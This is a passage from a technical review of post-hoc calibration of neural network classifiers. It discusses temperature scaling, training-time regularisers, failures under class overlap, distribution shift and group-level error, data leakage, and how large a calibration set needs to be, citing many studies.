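| Older tabular models, two classes | 832 | about 0.5 | quadratic, beta, spline | up to 0.6 | 0.003 to 0.004 |

Beta calibration resembles Platt scaling but weights ln p and ln(1 − p) separately. Spline calibration fits a smooth curve with a penalty on bending. Structured matrix scaling has as many parameters as matrix scaling but adds penalties that depend on the numbers of classes and calibration examples.

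Held-out calibration clearly helps in vision, though these results come from few experiments. On the many-class vision tasks, temperature scaling lowered the Brier score by 0.041, about four fifths of the largest reduction, and lowered the top-class ECE by 8.6 percentage points, compared with 8.9 for structured matrix scaling. On ImageNet, a mixture of the temperature-scaled probabilities, the original probabilities and a uniform distribution performed best.

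For tabular models the average gains are so small that several are hard to tell from zero. With newer models and many classes, the best calibrator lowered the Brier score by only 0.0003. One reason may be that, for each many-class tabular task, Berta and colleagues kept the settings with the lowest validation log loss, which already excludes badly overconfident models.

The largest failures came from calibrators that were too flexible or too coarse. On the many-class vision tasks, matrix scaling without penalties raised the Brier score by 0.10 and lowered accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Dirichlet calibration, a form of matrix scaling with simpler penalties, left the Brier score almost unchanged on average and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. Structured matrix scaling was the best method on these tasks, so having many parameters doesn't by itself make a calibrator fail.

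ECE is a poor guide here because it can improve while a classifier becomes far less accurate. On ImageNet, histogram binning with the same number of images in each bin improved ECE by 2.8 percentage points but lowered accuracy by 74 points. With 1,000 equally common classes, each class contains 0.1 percent of the images. If there are ten bins, the top bin for a class holds a tenth of all images, so at most 1 percent of the images in it can belong to that class. The average image falls into the top bin of 100 classes, which all get about the same probability. The classifier can no longer tell these classes apart, but ECE improves because the classifier's confidence is close to its low accuracy.

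Binning did less harm with fewer classes. On the two-class vision tasks, it lowered the Brier score by 0.026, although Platt scaling did better. CalArena doesn't cover language models, and it ran all its calibrators with fixed settings, so some might do better after tuning.

### Restraining confidence during training

Some methods reduce overconfidence during training, which might make the calibration set unnecessary. Label smoothing replaces the label 1 for the true class with 1 − ε + ε/K and the label 0 for each other class with ε/K, where K is the number of classes. With these labels, the network can't keep lowering its training loss by enlarging the logits. Focal loss, which Mukhoti and colleagues tested, gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently. Mixup trains on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportions.

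With two classes and ε = 0.1, the smoothed labels are 0.95 and 0.05. A network that fits them perfectly makes every prediction with 0.95 confidence. This would calibrate the earlier two-class network exactly, but only because that network is right on 95 percent of new examples. If it were right on 90 percent, the best ε would be 0.2. Finding the right ε therefore requires held-out labels, as finding the right temperature does.

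In *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Wang, Feng and Zhang tested whether regularizing a network during training still helps if the network is calibrated afterwards. They trained a 32-layer ResNet on three image datasets and a small convolutional network on 20 Newsgroups. The table gives the test ECE in percent before and after temperature scaling on held-out data, averaged over five runs. The logit penalty adds the size of the logits to the training loss.

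| Dataset | Log loss | Label smoothing | Logit penalty | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 3.03 → 0.72 | 1.84 → 1.35 | 1.85 → 1.22 | 1.01 → 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.43 → 0.95 | 2.72 → 2.54 | 2.93 → 2.71 | 3.00 → 1.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.53 → 1.35 | 2.27 → 1.37 | 8.07 → 3.92 | 2.34 → 2.14 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20.82 → 3.11 | 5.85 → 5.22 | 13.31 → 2.71 | 3.82 → 3.77 |

Before temperature scaling, the networks trained with plain log loss were by far the worst calibrated. After scaling, they were the best calibrated on every dataset except 20 Newsgroups, where the logit penalty did better. Some of the margins were negligible, such as the one over label smoothing on CIFAR-100. On all four datasets, the log-loss networks with scaling also had a lower ECE than any of the other networks without it.

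Wang and colleagues explain that restraining a network's confidence during training lowers it across the whole dataset until the average matches the accuracy. This removes information about which examples are hard, which a calibrator needs. They also tested a loss that does the opposite of focal loss, giving extra weight to examples the network already classifies confidently. It made the overconfidence worse, but in some cases the network was better calibrated after post-training correction than one trained with log loss.

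One weakness of the experiment is that Wang and colleagues chose the strength of each restraint by its ECE on the test data before scaling. This makes the restrained networks look better before scaling but may make them look worse afterward, when a milder setting might have worked better. ECE also doesn't measure accuracy, and on 20 Newsgroups the focal-loss network was 14 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary one.

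Singh, Bay and colleagues (2021) support this explanation with a direct measurement in *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and its Impact on Refinement*. They estimated how often a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. For a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10, the figure was 91 percent with log loss. It was only 76 percent with label smoothing and 84 percent with either mixup or focal loss, although all three of these methods lowered the ECE. Temperature scaling can do little to raise these figures because it mostly preserves the ranking of predictions by confidence.

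The damage was much smaller on ImageNet, where the figure fell by at most 1.6 percentage points. Singh and colleagues suspect this is because the ImageNet network overfitted less. Its training accuracy was only 78 percent, compared with more than 99 percent for the CIFAR networks.

The case against mixup is weaker than the one against label smoothing. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, mixup slightly raised accuracy and lowered the Brier score from 0.109 to 0.098. Singh and colleagues didn't measure the Brier score after calibration, so we can't tell whether mixup still has an advantage over an ordinary network with a calibrator.

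Later papers mostly agree with Wang and colleagues. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, report that most methods for improving confidence estimates make it harder to detect misclassified examples. Berta and colleagues (2025) repeat the original finding without qualification. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists focal loss and label smoothing as alternatives to a calibrator, but cites Wang and colleagues for the point that overconfidence isn't always the main problem.

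*A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2022) argues for calibrating during training, which can adjust millions of weights, whereas a calibrator has few parameters. It reports a training loss that calibrates about as well as held-out methods without a held-out set, which is useful when there is no labelled data to spare. This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues, who asked whether restraint during training adds anything when a calibrator is also used. However, using the loss requires training the network again, and according to *h-calibration* (2025), modified training methods tend to lower accuracy.

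## What does a calibration set leave unrepaired?

A calibration set can correct the size of an overfitted network's logits, but it can't restore information that the network lost by fitting noise. It also corrects confidence only on average, over inputs like those in the set. A corrected network can still give badly wrong probabilities for some classes or groups of people, or under new conditions. If some calibration examples closely resemble training examples, the correction is too weak even for ordinary new inputs.

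### The length and direction of the weights

In the Gaussian model of Berta and colleagues, temperature scaling corrects the length of a linear classifier's weight vector but not its direction. The expertise level, which determines accuracy, is

a = ‖w*‖_Σ × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the classifier's weights and the true weights w*, measured with the covariance Σ. If weights pointing exactly along w* give 95 percent accuracy, weights turned by 30 degrees give 92 percent, and weights turned by 45 degrees give 88 percent.

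Suppose each input has two features, which independently take the value +1 or −1 with equal probability. The label is positive 90 percent of the time when the first feature is +1 and 10 percent of the time when it is −1. The second feature is unrelated to the label, but the two may correlate by chance in a small training set. Model A uses only the first feature, while model B gives both equal weight.

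| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4.39 and 0 | 2.20 and 2.20 |
| Confidence before correction | 0.988 | 0.988 or 0.5, half the time each |
| Best temperature | 2 | 2 |
| Confidence after correction | 0.9 | 0.9 or 0.5, half the time each |
| Accuracy | 90% | 70% |
| ECE after correction | 0 | 0 |
| Log loss after correction | 0.325 | 0.509 |

Both models end up perfectly calibrated. When the two features disagree, model B's score is zero and it outputs a probability of 0.5. That is correct on average, but the true probability is 0.9 for half of these inputs and 0.1 for the other half. A calibrator receives the same score for all of them, so it can't assign them different probabilities, however flexible it is and however much data it has.

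The extra 0.184 in model B's log loss is its grouping loss, which comes from giving the same score to inputs with different true probabilities. The other 0.325 is irreducible loss, which comes from noise in the labels. Together they make up the refinement error.

Preventing this damage requires a change to training, such as more data, stronger regularization or earlier stopping. Wu and colleagues analysed early-stopped logistic regression, whose predictions approach the true probability for each input. This requires a weight vector with the right direction as well as the right length. Long training doesn't always harm the direction, though, since accuracy rose in Guo and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment.

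### Overlapping classes

A network can also lose information about which wrong class is the likely alternative. Chidambaram and Ge (2024) proved in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* that temperature scaling fails badly in this case when there are many classes.

Their simplest construction places k equally common classes on a line, in pairs. Each class's inputs are spread evenly over an interval of length 1. Within a pair, the second interval starts a distance α after the first does, so the two classes overlap on a stretch of length 1 − α, where an input is equally likely to belong to either. Different pairs never overlap.

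The theorem makes two assumptions about the network:

1. On every training example, the true class's logit exceeds all the others by more than ln k, and the logits of the wrong classes lie within a constant of one another.
2. In the overlaps, the true class's logit barely changes within a short distance of many of the training examples.

Chidambaram and Ge measure calibration error by the excess log loss, which is the expected log loss minus what the true probabilities would give. They proved that it is at least a constant times

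(1 − α − 1/k) × ln k,

even if an oracle that knows the true probabilities chooses the temperature. A classifier that gives every class a probability of 1/k also has an excess loss that grows like ln k. This is the sense in which temperature scaling becomes "no better than random".

For example, with 100 classes and α = 0.5, half of all inputs fall in an overlap. Suppose the network is equally confident everywhere and, in the overlaps, predicts the class of the nearest training example. It is right on every input outside the overlaps and on half of those inside, so its accuracy is 75 percent. The best temperature gives the predicted class a probability of 0.75 and spreads the remaining 0.25 evenly over the other 99 classes, about 0.0025 each. In an overlap, the partner class is correct half the time, so 0.0025 is far too low.

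Temperature scaling leaves an excess log loss of 1.36 in this example, much better than the 4.26 from giving every class the same probability. The theorem is only that both losses grow at the same rate as classes are added. The top-class ECE is zero, because the network's top confidence is 0.75 and its prediction is right 75 percent of the time. The failure is in the whole vector of probabilities, so someone who uses only the top confidence wouldn't notice it.

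Matrix scaling can keep the excess loss from growing with ln k because it lets the logit of one class affect the corrected logits of the others. In the example, it could give 0.75 to the predicted class and 0.25 to its partner, which lowers the excess loss to 0.22 for any number of classes. It can't remove the remaining 0.22 because the network's logits are the same inside and outside the overlaps. Matrix scaling also has to learn which classes are partners from the calibration set, and it easily overfits without suitable penalties.

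Chidambaram and Ge also proved a positive result for a form of mixup that blends d + 1 nearby examples at a time instead of two, where d is the number of input dimensions. Many blends of examples from both classes fall in the overlap, so the network learns during training to give both classes a substantial probability there. The excess loss then stays below a constant, regardless of the overlap and the number of classes. The constant need not be small, and the proof needs further assumptions, such as a wide gap between classes that don't overlap. Blending thousands of images at a time isn't practical, so the image experiments used ordinary mixup with two.

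In those experiments, Chidambaram and Ge trained a ResNeXt-50 for 200 epochs without augmentation or weight decay, and set aside 10 percent of the data for calibration. They created overlaps by pairing the classes and switching a share of each class's labels to its partner. The table gives the test log loss, with the last column showing the loss for a classifier that gives every class the same probability.

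| Dataset | Switched labels | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Mixup | Equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0% | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 2.30 |
| SVHN | 50% | 4.61 | 4.18 | 1.50 | 2.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 2.21 | 2.01 | 0.82 | 2.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 6.57 | 5.95 | 1.77 | 2.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0% | 6.02 | 5.50 | 2.46 | 4.61 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50% | 8.78 | 8.02 | 3.54 | 4.61 |

These results overstate the failure of temperature scaling. A very large T gives every class nearly the same probability, so the best temperature should do at least about as well as the last column. In four of the six rows, the fitted temperature did much worse. It also lowered the log loss by about 9 percent in every row, despite the different datasets and noise levels, as if the search had stopped at roughly the same temperature each time. The fitted temperature also did much worse than a large T would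 have on simulated data from two heavily overlapping classes, with a log loss of 4.30 instead of 0.69.

The evidence for the theorem's first assumption is also incomplete. On the CIFAR-100 training images, the largest logit averaged 18.6 and the second largest 5.5, which confirms the wide gap at the top. But the argument also depends on the wrong classes having nearly equal logits, which these averages don't show. If a network gives a photograph of a cat a higher logit for dog than for truck, raising T moves more of the probability to dog than to truck, and temperature scaling does better than the theorem suggests.

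### New conditions

The case for a calibration set depends on later inputs coming from the same distribution. Suppose the earlier two-class network, corrected from a confidence of 0.999 to 0.95, classifies foggy photographs. If its accuracy drops to 80 percent and its logits stay the same size, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. It would now need a temperature of about 5 instead of 2.35, which can't be estimated from the original calibration set.

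Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, measured the effect on image classifiers. They altered test images in many ways, such as rotation and shearing, at ten strengths each. As a simple remedy, they also tried fitting the calibrator on held-out images with added random noise, ranging from none to enough to reduce accuracy to chance. The table gives some of the ECEs, averaged over all the altered test images.

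| Dataset | Network | Uncorrected | T fitted on clean images | T fitted on noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | 0.323 | 0.158 | 0.053 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 0.202 | 0.176 | 0.083 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.130 | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| ImageNet | VGG-19 | 0.057 | 0.045 | 0.093 |
| ImageNet | EfficientNet-B7 | 0.092 | 0.135 | 0.074 |
| ImageNet | MobileNetV2 | 0.063 | 0.143 | 0.099 |

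Fitting on clean images lowered the ECE of nine of the eleven networks tested, five of them by more than half, but raised it for two of the ImageNet networks. Fitting on noisy images helped a lot on CIFAR-10, even though the test set contained different alterations, but the results on ImageNet were mixed. A single temperature fitted to such a mixture is also a compromise, and is probably too high for clean images.

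Some newer networks start out underconfident, and correcting this can worsen their calibration on corrupted images. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, fitted calibrators on a tenth of the ImageNet validation images. Temperature scaling raised the confidence of ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, and lowered its ECE on clean images from 0.094 to 0.016. But corrupting the images lowers accuracy more than confidence, and the original underconfidence had offset this. For EVA, a recent vision transformer, temperature scaling raised the ECE on the most heavily corrupted images by 0.034. An older ResNet and vision transformer still benefited from correction on two sets of naturally shifted photographs. An overfitted network is like these older models, because lowering its confidence is usually right for both the original and shifted data, even if the correction is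 too small.

Two 2026 papers tested networks that remained miscalibrated on shifted data after temperature scaling. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on top of 16 frozen image networks, most of them pretrained on either satellite images or ordinary photographs, and fitted T on 400 clean images per dataset. Under moderately heavy simulated cloud, temperature scaling raised the average ECE from 0.400 to 0.403 for the networks pretrained on satellite images and from 0.241 to 0.251 for those pretrained on ordinary photographs. A Gaussian-process classifier, which tends to be less certain about unfamiliar inputs, roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* found that temperature scaling only partly reduced the overconfidence of a preference-trained language model, Mistral-7B,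 on data from a different distribution.

Reweighting the calibration examples can sometimes adapt the correction without new labels. If night photographs make up 10 percent of the calibration set but 50 percent of the images in use, each can count five times as much, and each daytime photograph five ninths as much. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) gives the two conditions for this: the probability of each label given the input must stay the same, and the calibration set must cover the kinds of input that occur in use. If foggy photographs occur in use but not in the calibration set, no weights can make up for that, and the practitioner needs labelled examples of them.

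### Opposite errors in different groups

Average calibration can hide errors that cancel between groups. Suppose a diagnostic network makes 100 predictions for women and 100 for men, all at a confidence of 0.8, and gets 90 right for the women and 70 for the men. It is right on 160 of 200 predictions, so it is calibrated at this level overall, but its confidence is 10 percentage points too low for women and 10 too high for men. Changing the temperature T would improve calibration for one group and worsen it for the other.

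Multicalibration requires calibration within every one of a chosen collection of groups, which may overlap. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced the idea as a protection against discrimination. For two-class problems, Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, define the multicalibration error as the largest value of

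| E[ c(x) × w(f(x)) × (y − f(x)) ] |

over all the groups and prediction ranges considered. Here f(x) is the predicted probability, y is the label (0 or 1), c(x) is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, and w selects a range of predictions. If the 0.8 in the example is the predicted probability of a disease, the expression is zero for the whole population but 0.05 for women, because they are half of the population and the prediction is off by 0.10.

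The original algorithm searches held-out data for a group and a range of predictions where this error is too large. It shifts those predictions to remove the error and repeats the search until it finds no more errors that large. Every combination of group and range needs enough examples, so the algorithm needs much more data than fitting a temperature does. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) cites a recent result that reaching an error of ε requires roughly 1/ε³ examples for a finite collection of groups. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many examples.

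Examples held out for calibration might be more useful for training the network. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, compared using data for calibration and using it for training on five tabular, two text and two image datasets, with 10 to 20 groups in each. Their baseline models trained on all the available data. For the alternatives, they held out between 5 and 100 percent of the training data on the tabular tasks, and 20 or 40 percent on the others. The table gives the calibration error of the worst-off group, measured with a smoothed version of ECE.

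| Model | Data | Training only | Original multicalibration algorithm | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | medical survey (MEPS) | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.089 |
| Naive Bayes | medical survey (MEPS) | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.122 |
| DistilBERT | online comments | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| ResNet-56 | product reviews | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.078 |

Simple neural networks gained almost nothing from multicalibration on four of the five tabular datasets. On the fifth, a set of mortgage applications, it noticeably lowered the worst group's error. The best result on that dataset came from holding out 40 percent of the training data, which lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. Models that were badly calibrated to begin with, such as naive Bayes, gained much more.

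On text and images, the original multicalibration algorithm lowered the worst group's error in five of six cases, sometimes by half or more. The largest reduction, from 0.07 to 0.02, was for a vision transformer that detects cancer in tissue images. Isotonic regression, which uses no group information, lowered the error in four of the six and beat the multicalibration algorithm on the online comments. It also has no settings to tune, whereas Hansen and colleagues had to search many settings to find multicalibrated models that beat the baseline. A sensible first step is therefore to fit an ordinary calibrator and then check each group's error.

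The results in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) agree only in part. The uncorrected baseline was already close to multicalibrated on one dataset, but a separate correction usually reduced the error further.

In September 2026, Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, took up the question of whether multicalibration is worth the training data it uses. They trace part of the difficulty to rounding. Standard algorithms sort the predictions into bins in every round, each bin needs enough examples, and a poor choice of bin width can do more damage with each round. Their method instead passes the previous prediction to the next model as an extra feature,

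f_{t+1}(x) = a(x, f_t(x)),

and continues until no available model a lowers the squared error by more than a set amount. It rounds only the final predictions. They proved that the result is multicalibrated if the models a can adjust predictions separately for each group within each range of predictions. But models that flexible need more data themselves, and Globus-Harris and Livni Navon say that their method doesn't necessarily beat the usual requirement of about 1/ε⁴ examples for boosting. The method makes the choice of bin width easier, since it can wait until training is over, but it doesn't overturn the finding that holding out data for multicalibration often fails to pay.

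Using labels that are easier to collect also reduces the work of building a calibration set. Futami and Ishida show how to estimate and correct multicalibration error from a sample of known positive cases and a sample of unlabelled ones, provided the overall share of positives is known. A hospital could then use confirmed diagnoses without having to establish which of its other patients are healthy.

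### Calibration examples that resemble the training data

A calibration set works because the network makes mistakes on it as often as on new inputs. Near-duplicates of training examples break this condition even if no example appears in both sets. Suppose a share s of the two-class network's calibration examples are so similar to training examples that it gets all of them right. With 95 percent accuracy on the rest, its accuracy on the whole calibration set is

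0.95 + 0.05 s.

If a fifth of the calibration examples are near-duplicates of training examples, temperature scaling sets the confidence to 0.96, which is one percentage point too high for new inputs. If half are near-duplicates, the confidence is 0.975, which is 2.5 points too high. In general, the remaining overconfidence is the share of near-duplicates, s, times the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on new data, so leakage does the most harm to the most overfitted networks. If every example is a near-duplicate, the result is the same as fitting the calibrator on the training set.

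The test set often comes from the same random split as the calibration set and contains the same share of near-duplicates. The corrected network then looks calibrated on the test set, and the error appears only once the network is in use. An example in the calibration set can also have a near-duplicate in the test set. When Hekler and colleagues tested on corrupted copies of ImageNet photographs, they left out the copies of every photograph they had used for calibration.

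Medical data often contain several records of the same patient. Suppose 1,000 patients have five scans each and a researcher holds out a random 10 percent of the scans. For any held-out scan, the chance that the patient's other four scans are all held out too is about 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. If the network has learned to recognise individual patients, almost every calibration example is therefore compromised. The researcher should hold out whole patients if the network is meant for new patients. The same applies to frames from one video or documents from one author.

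A language model may have seen a public set of questions and answers during pre-training, so a developer who holds out part of that set for calibration may be using answers the model has memorised. If so, the fitted temperature will be too low for new questions, and splitting the set more carefully won't help. It would be safer to calibrate on data that are private or were written after the model's training data were collected.

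## How much data should be set aside for calibration?

For temperature scaling, about 1,000 examples are usually enough, and a few hundred may be enough if the network misclassifies a few dozen of them. Calibrators with more parameters need thousands or more. Holding out more examples improves the calibrator but leaves fewer to train the network. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (Berta, Bach and Jordan, 2023) describes this trade-off. The best fraction to hold out shrinks as the dataset grows.

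### Sampling error in a single temperature

The two-class network described earlier assigns a confidence of 0.999 to every prediction but is right 95 percent of the time. Temperature scaling sets its confidence to the share of correct predictions in the calibration set, so any sampling error in that share becomes a calibration error.

With 100 calibration examples, the network makes five errors on average, and between three and seven about three times in four. The right temperature is 2.35, but three errors give a temperature of 2.0 and a confidence of 0.97, while seven give a temperature of 2.7 and a confidence of 0.93.

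If a network is 95 percent accurate, the chance that it classifies all 20 examples in a calibration set correctly is 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent. When that happens, fitting the temperature T drives it towards 0, as it does on a training set that the network has fully fitted, and the network becomes more overconfident than it was before.

The problem shrinks with more data, as the table shows. The standard error of the measured accuracy is √(0.95 × 0.05 / n) for n examples, and the last column gives the fitted T when that accuracy is one standard error too high or too low.

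| Calibration examples | Expected errors | Chance of no errors | Standard error of accuracy | Range of T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 36% | 0.049 | 1.0 to 3.1 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.6% | 0.022 | 1.9 to 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 50 | negligible | 0.007 | 2.2 to 2.5 |
| 5,000 | 250 | negligible | 0.003 | 2.3 to 2.4 |

With 1,000 calibration examples, the corrected confidence is typically within 0.7 percentage points of the true accuracy, compared with an overconfidence of 4.9 points before correction. Increasing the set to 5,000 examples reduces the error by only another 0.4 points.

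The number of errors in a calibration set matters more than the number of examples. A network that is right 99 percent of the time has a 37 percent chance of making no errors on 100 examples. It needs 5,000 examples to make about 50 errors, while a network that is right 95 percent of the time needs only 1,000. A very accurate network therefore needs a larger calibration set if its users care whether the risk of a mistake is 1 percent or 2 percent.

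One way to prevent the worst failure with small sets is to add one imaginary correct prediction and one imaginary error, a form of Laplace smoothing, though this can't replace the missing data. With 20 correct predictions out of 20, the estimated accuracy becomes 21/22, or 0.955, and T comes out at 2.27, which is close to the right value only by luck. A network that is right 99.9 percent of the time would get the same 0.955 and end up underconfident by more than four percentage points.

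### Why more parameters need more data

Each parameter of a calibrator picks up its own sampling error. A standard result in statistics puts a number on the damage. If some setting of the calibrator's d parameters gives the right correction, and n is large compared with d, the fitted calibrator's expected log loss on new data exceeds the best possible value by about

d / (2n).

For one temperature and 1,000 examples, the excess loss is 0.0005, far less than the 0.147 by which the correction reduces the loss in the two-class example. The excess is small because the loss is nearly flat around the best temperature. The error in T shrinks like 1/√n, and the excess loss is proportional to the square of that error.

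Setting d / (2n) to 0.01 gives n = 50d. The next table applies this rule to four calibrators.

| Calibrator | 10 classes | 100 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One temperature | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| One temperature per class | 500 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Vector scaling | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Matrix scaling | 5,500 | 505,000 | 50 million |

These figures are rough, and 50 examples is too few for a network that makes few errors. But they explain why matrix scaling did well in Guo and colleagues' experiments with 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and failed with as many from CIFAR-100. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes vector scaling as a compromise between flexibility and a small number of parameters.

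A calibration method needs less data than its parameter count suggests when something else restricts the fit. Penalties do this in the structured matrix scaling of the CalArena benchmark. Isotonic regression is restricted by the rule that its fitted function can never decrease. Berta and colleagues (2023) compared it with a binning method without this rule, using a logistic regression model for two types of forest cover. As the number of bins grew, ordinary binning began to overfit the calibration set and its test log loss rose. Isotonic regression stopped adding bins at about the point where its test log loss was lowest.

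### What theory guarantees

The best guarantees are for histogram binning in two-class problems. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, consider n calibration examples in B bins of equal size. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − α, the corrected probability in every bin is within

√( ln(2B/α) / (2(⌊n/B⌋ − 1)) )

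of the true frequency, where ⌊n/B⌋ is n/B rounded down. The error is therefore of order √(B log B / n). Each bin has about n/B examples from which to estimate its frequency, which gives the factor B/n. The logarithm is the price of making the guarantee hold in all the bins at once. Halving the error takes four times as much data, and doubling the number of bins takes slightly more than twice as much.

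Fewer bins make the guarantee stronger but erase more of the differences between predictions. Gupta and Ramdas suggest the following compromises for α = 0.1. The last column gives their bound on the ECE averaged over possible calibration sets. This bound is about √(B/2n) for a slightly randomised version of the method.

| Calibration examples | Suggested bins | Largest error in any bin | Average ECE |
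|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.108 | 0.050 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 0.073 | 0.032 |
| 20,000 | 22 | 0.058 | 0.023 |

These bounds hold for any network, however overfitted, and any data distribution, as long as the calibration examples are independent of training and come from the same distribution as later inputs.

Histogram binning uses the calibration set twice, first to place the bin edges and then to estimate the frequency in each bin. Gupta and Ramdas proved that the same examples can be used for both steps. Once the edges are fixed, the other examples in a bin behave like fresh independent draws from that bin, so only the few examples that mark the edges must be left out of the frequency estimates. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) had used separate parts of the calibration set for the two steps to avoid overfitting.

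With ten bins and a target error of at most 0.1 for 90 percent of predictions, the guarantee for the split version requires about 17,500 examples, and the one for the unsplit version requires 1,500. When Gupta and Ramdas tested both on credit card default records with a logistic regression model, the split version reached the target with 1,000 examples and the unsplit version with 500. The guarantee for the unsplit version therefore requires about three times as many examples as the test needed, because it has to hold for every possible distribution.

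Temperature scaling cannot have a guarantee of this kind because its outputs span a continuous range. Gupta and Ramdas cite a proof that a calibrator can have one only if its outputs are limited to a set of discrete values, as they are with binning.

*On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence* (Zhao, Chen and Oymak, 2020) bounds how far the fitted temperature falls short of the best one, for networks with bounded logits and a loss between 0 and 1. For a single temperature fitted to n calibration examples, the bound is of order 1/√n, apart from a logarithmic factor, and doesn't depend on the number of classes K. Class-wise temperature scaling fits a separate temperature for each predicted class. If the network predicts all the classes about equally often, its bound is of order √(K/n), because each temperature is fitted to only about n/K examples.

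These bounds show how the amount of data needed grows with the number of classes, but they are too loose for choosing the size of a calibration set. With 5,000 examples and 95 percent confidence, one term of the bound for a single temperature is already 0.22, on a loss that can't exceed 1.

Zhao and colleagues' experiments show how much the extra temperatures can help. They gave 30 percent of the training images in half of the classes random labels, which made the network less confident in those classes than in the others. On CIFAR-10, the ECE of the worst class was 21.1 percent before correction, 13.9 percent with one temperature and 5.5 percent with one per class. On CIFAR-100 it fell by a much smaller proportion, from 36.8 percent to 32.7 and 23.7 percent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 is easier to overfit, so calibration has more effect there. Another likely reason is that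 both calibration sets had 5,000 images, which is 500 per class on CIFAR-10 but only 50 on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 also has fewer test images per class, about 100, so chance alone adds a good deal to the worst class's measured ECE.

### Measurements with smaller calibration sets

Liang, Guo and colleagues measured the effect of calibration set size in *Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers* (2026). They fitted calibrators for a Swin-Tiny, a small vision transformer, on between 250 and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and tested them on another 5,000. With temperature scaling, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.0106 with 5,000 calibration images and 0.0244 with 250. It changed by less than 0.0001 between 2,500 and 5,000 images.

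The ECE was about 0.148 before correction, so calibrating on even 250 images removed more than four fifths of it. The rise in ECE at 250 images is also about what sampling error would produce. For a network that is right 90 percent of the time, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 0.019 with 250 examples and 0.004 with 5,000.

Liang and colleagues also tried two calibrators that adjust confidence using two quantities instead of one. These calibrators' ECEs rose more steeply, from 0.0103 to 0.0353 and from 0.0114 to 0.0342. Even with 5,000 images they were no better than temperature scaling, so the extra flexibility did not help here.

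The evidence comes from one trained network, with five random subsets at each size. The network was underconfident before correction, probably because its training included label smoothing and blended images. Sampling error affects the fitted temperature in much the same way whether it has to rise or fall, so the result should also hold for an overfitted network of similar accuracy.

*Interpretable structural temperature scaling for calibrating graph neural networks and point-cloud segmentation* (Huang, 2026) identifies a calibration set size at which a more flexible calibrator performs as well as a simpler one. The networks classify items in a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations. Huang's calibrator has 12 parameters and sets a separate temperature for each item, based on features such as whether its neighbours get the same label. The table gives the test log loss on three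 citation graphs after Huang shrank the calibration sets.

| Share of calibration set kept | Examples kept on the smallest graph | One temperature | 12 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 14 | 0.643 | 0.827 |
| 25% | about 34 | 0.613 | 0.679 |
| 50% | about 67 | 0.607 | 0.604 |

With full calibration sets and more graphs, the 12-parameter calibrator had the best average rank for log loss among the 12 methods compared. Huang recommends a single temperature, or a close variant, for fewer than about 100 calibration examples.

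*Better Classifier Calibration for Small Data Sets* (Alasalmi, Suutala and colleagues, 2020) gives a much higher minimum of about 1,000 to 2,000 calibration examples. The paper takes this figure from earlier work and says it applies especially to methods that assume no formula for the correction, such as isotonic regression. If the calibration set is 10 percent of the training data, the practitioner needs at least 10,000 labelled examples, plus a test set.

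Many datasets are far smaller than that. One dataset in experiments by Alasalmi and colleagues had only 200 examples, so holding out 10 percent left at most 20 for calibration. They conclude that the usual split fails on small datasets, at least with the flexible variant of isotonic regression they mainly used. They tested random forests, naive Bayes, support vector machines and networks with one hidden layer, but not deep networks.

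The two recommendations are compatible because they concern different calibrators. A few hundred examples are enough to fit a single temperature, but not to estimate a calibration curve whose shape is unknown.

### What a smaller training set costs

Holding out data leaves less for training, so the network makes more mistakes and becomes more overconfident. In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, half of the CIFAR-100 classes had only a tenth as many training images as the rest. On that half, the network's accuracy was 39.6 percent and its average confidence was 72.8 percent, compared with 84.1 and 90.9 percent on the other half. A calibrator can correct much of the extra overconfidence but not the extra mistakes.

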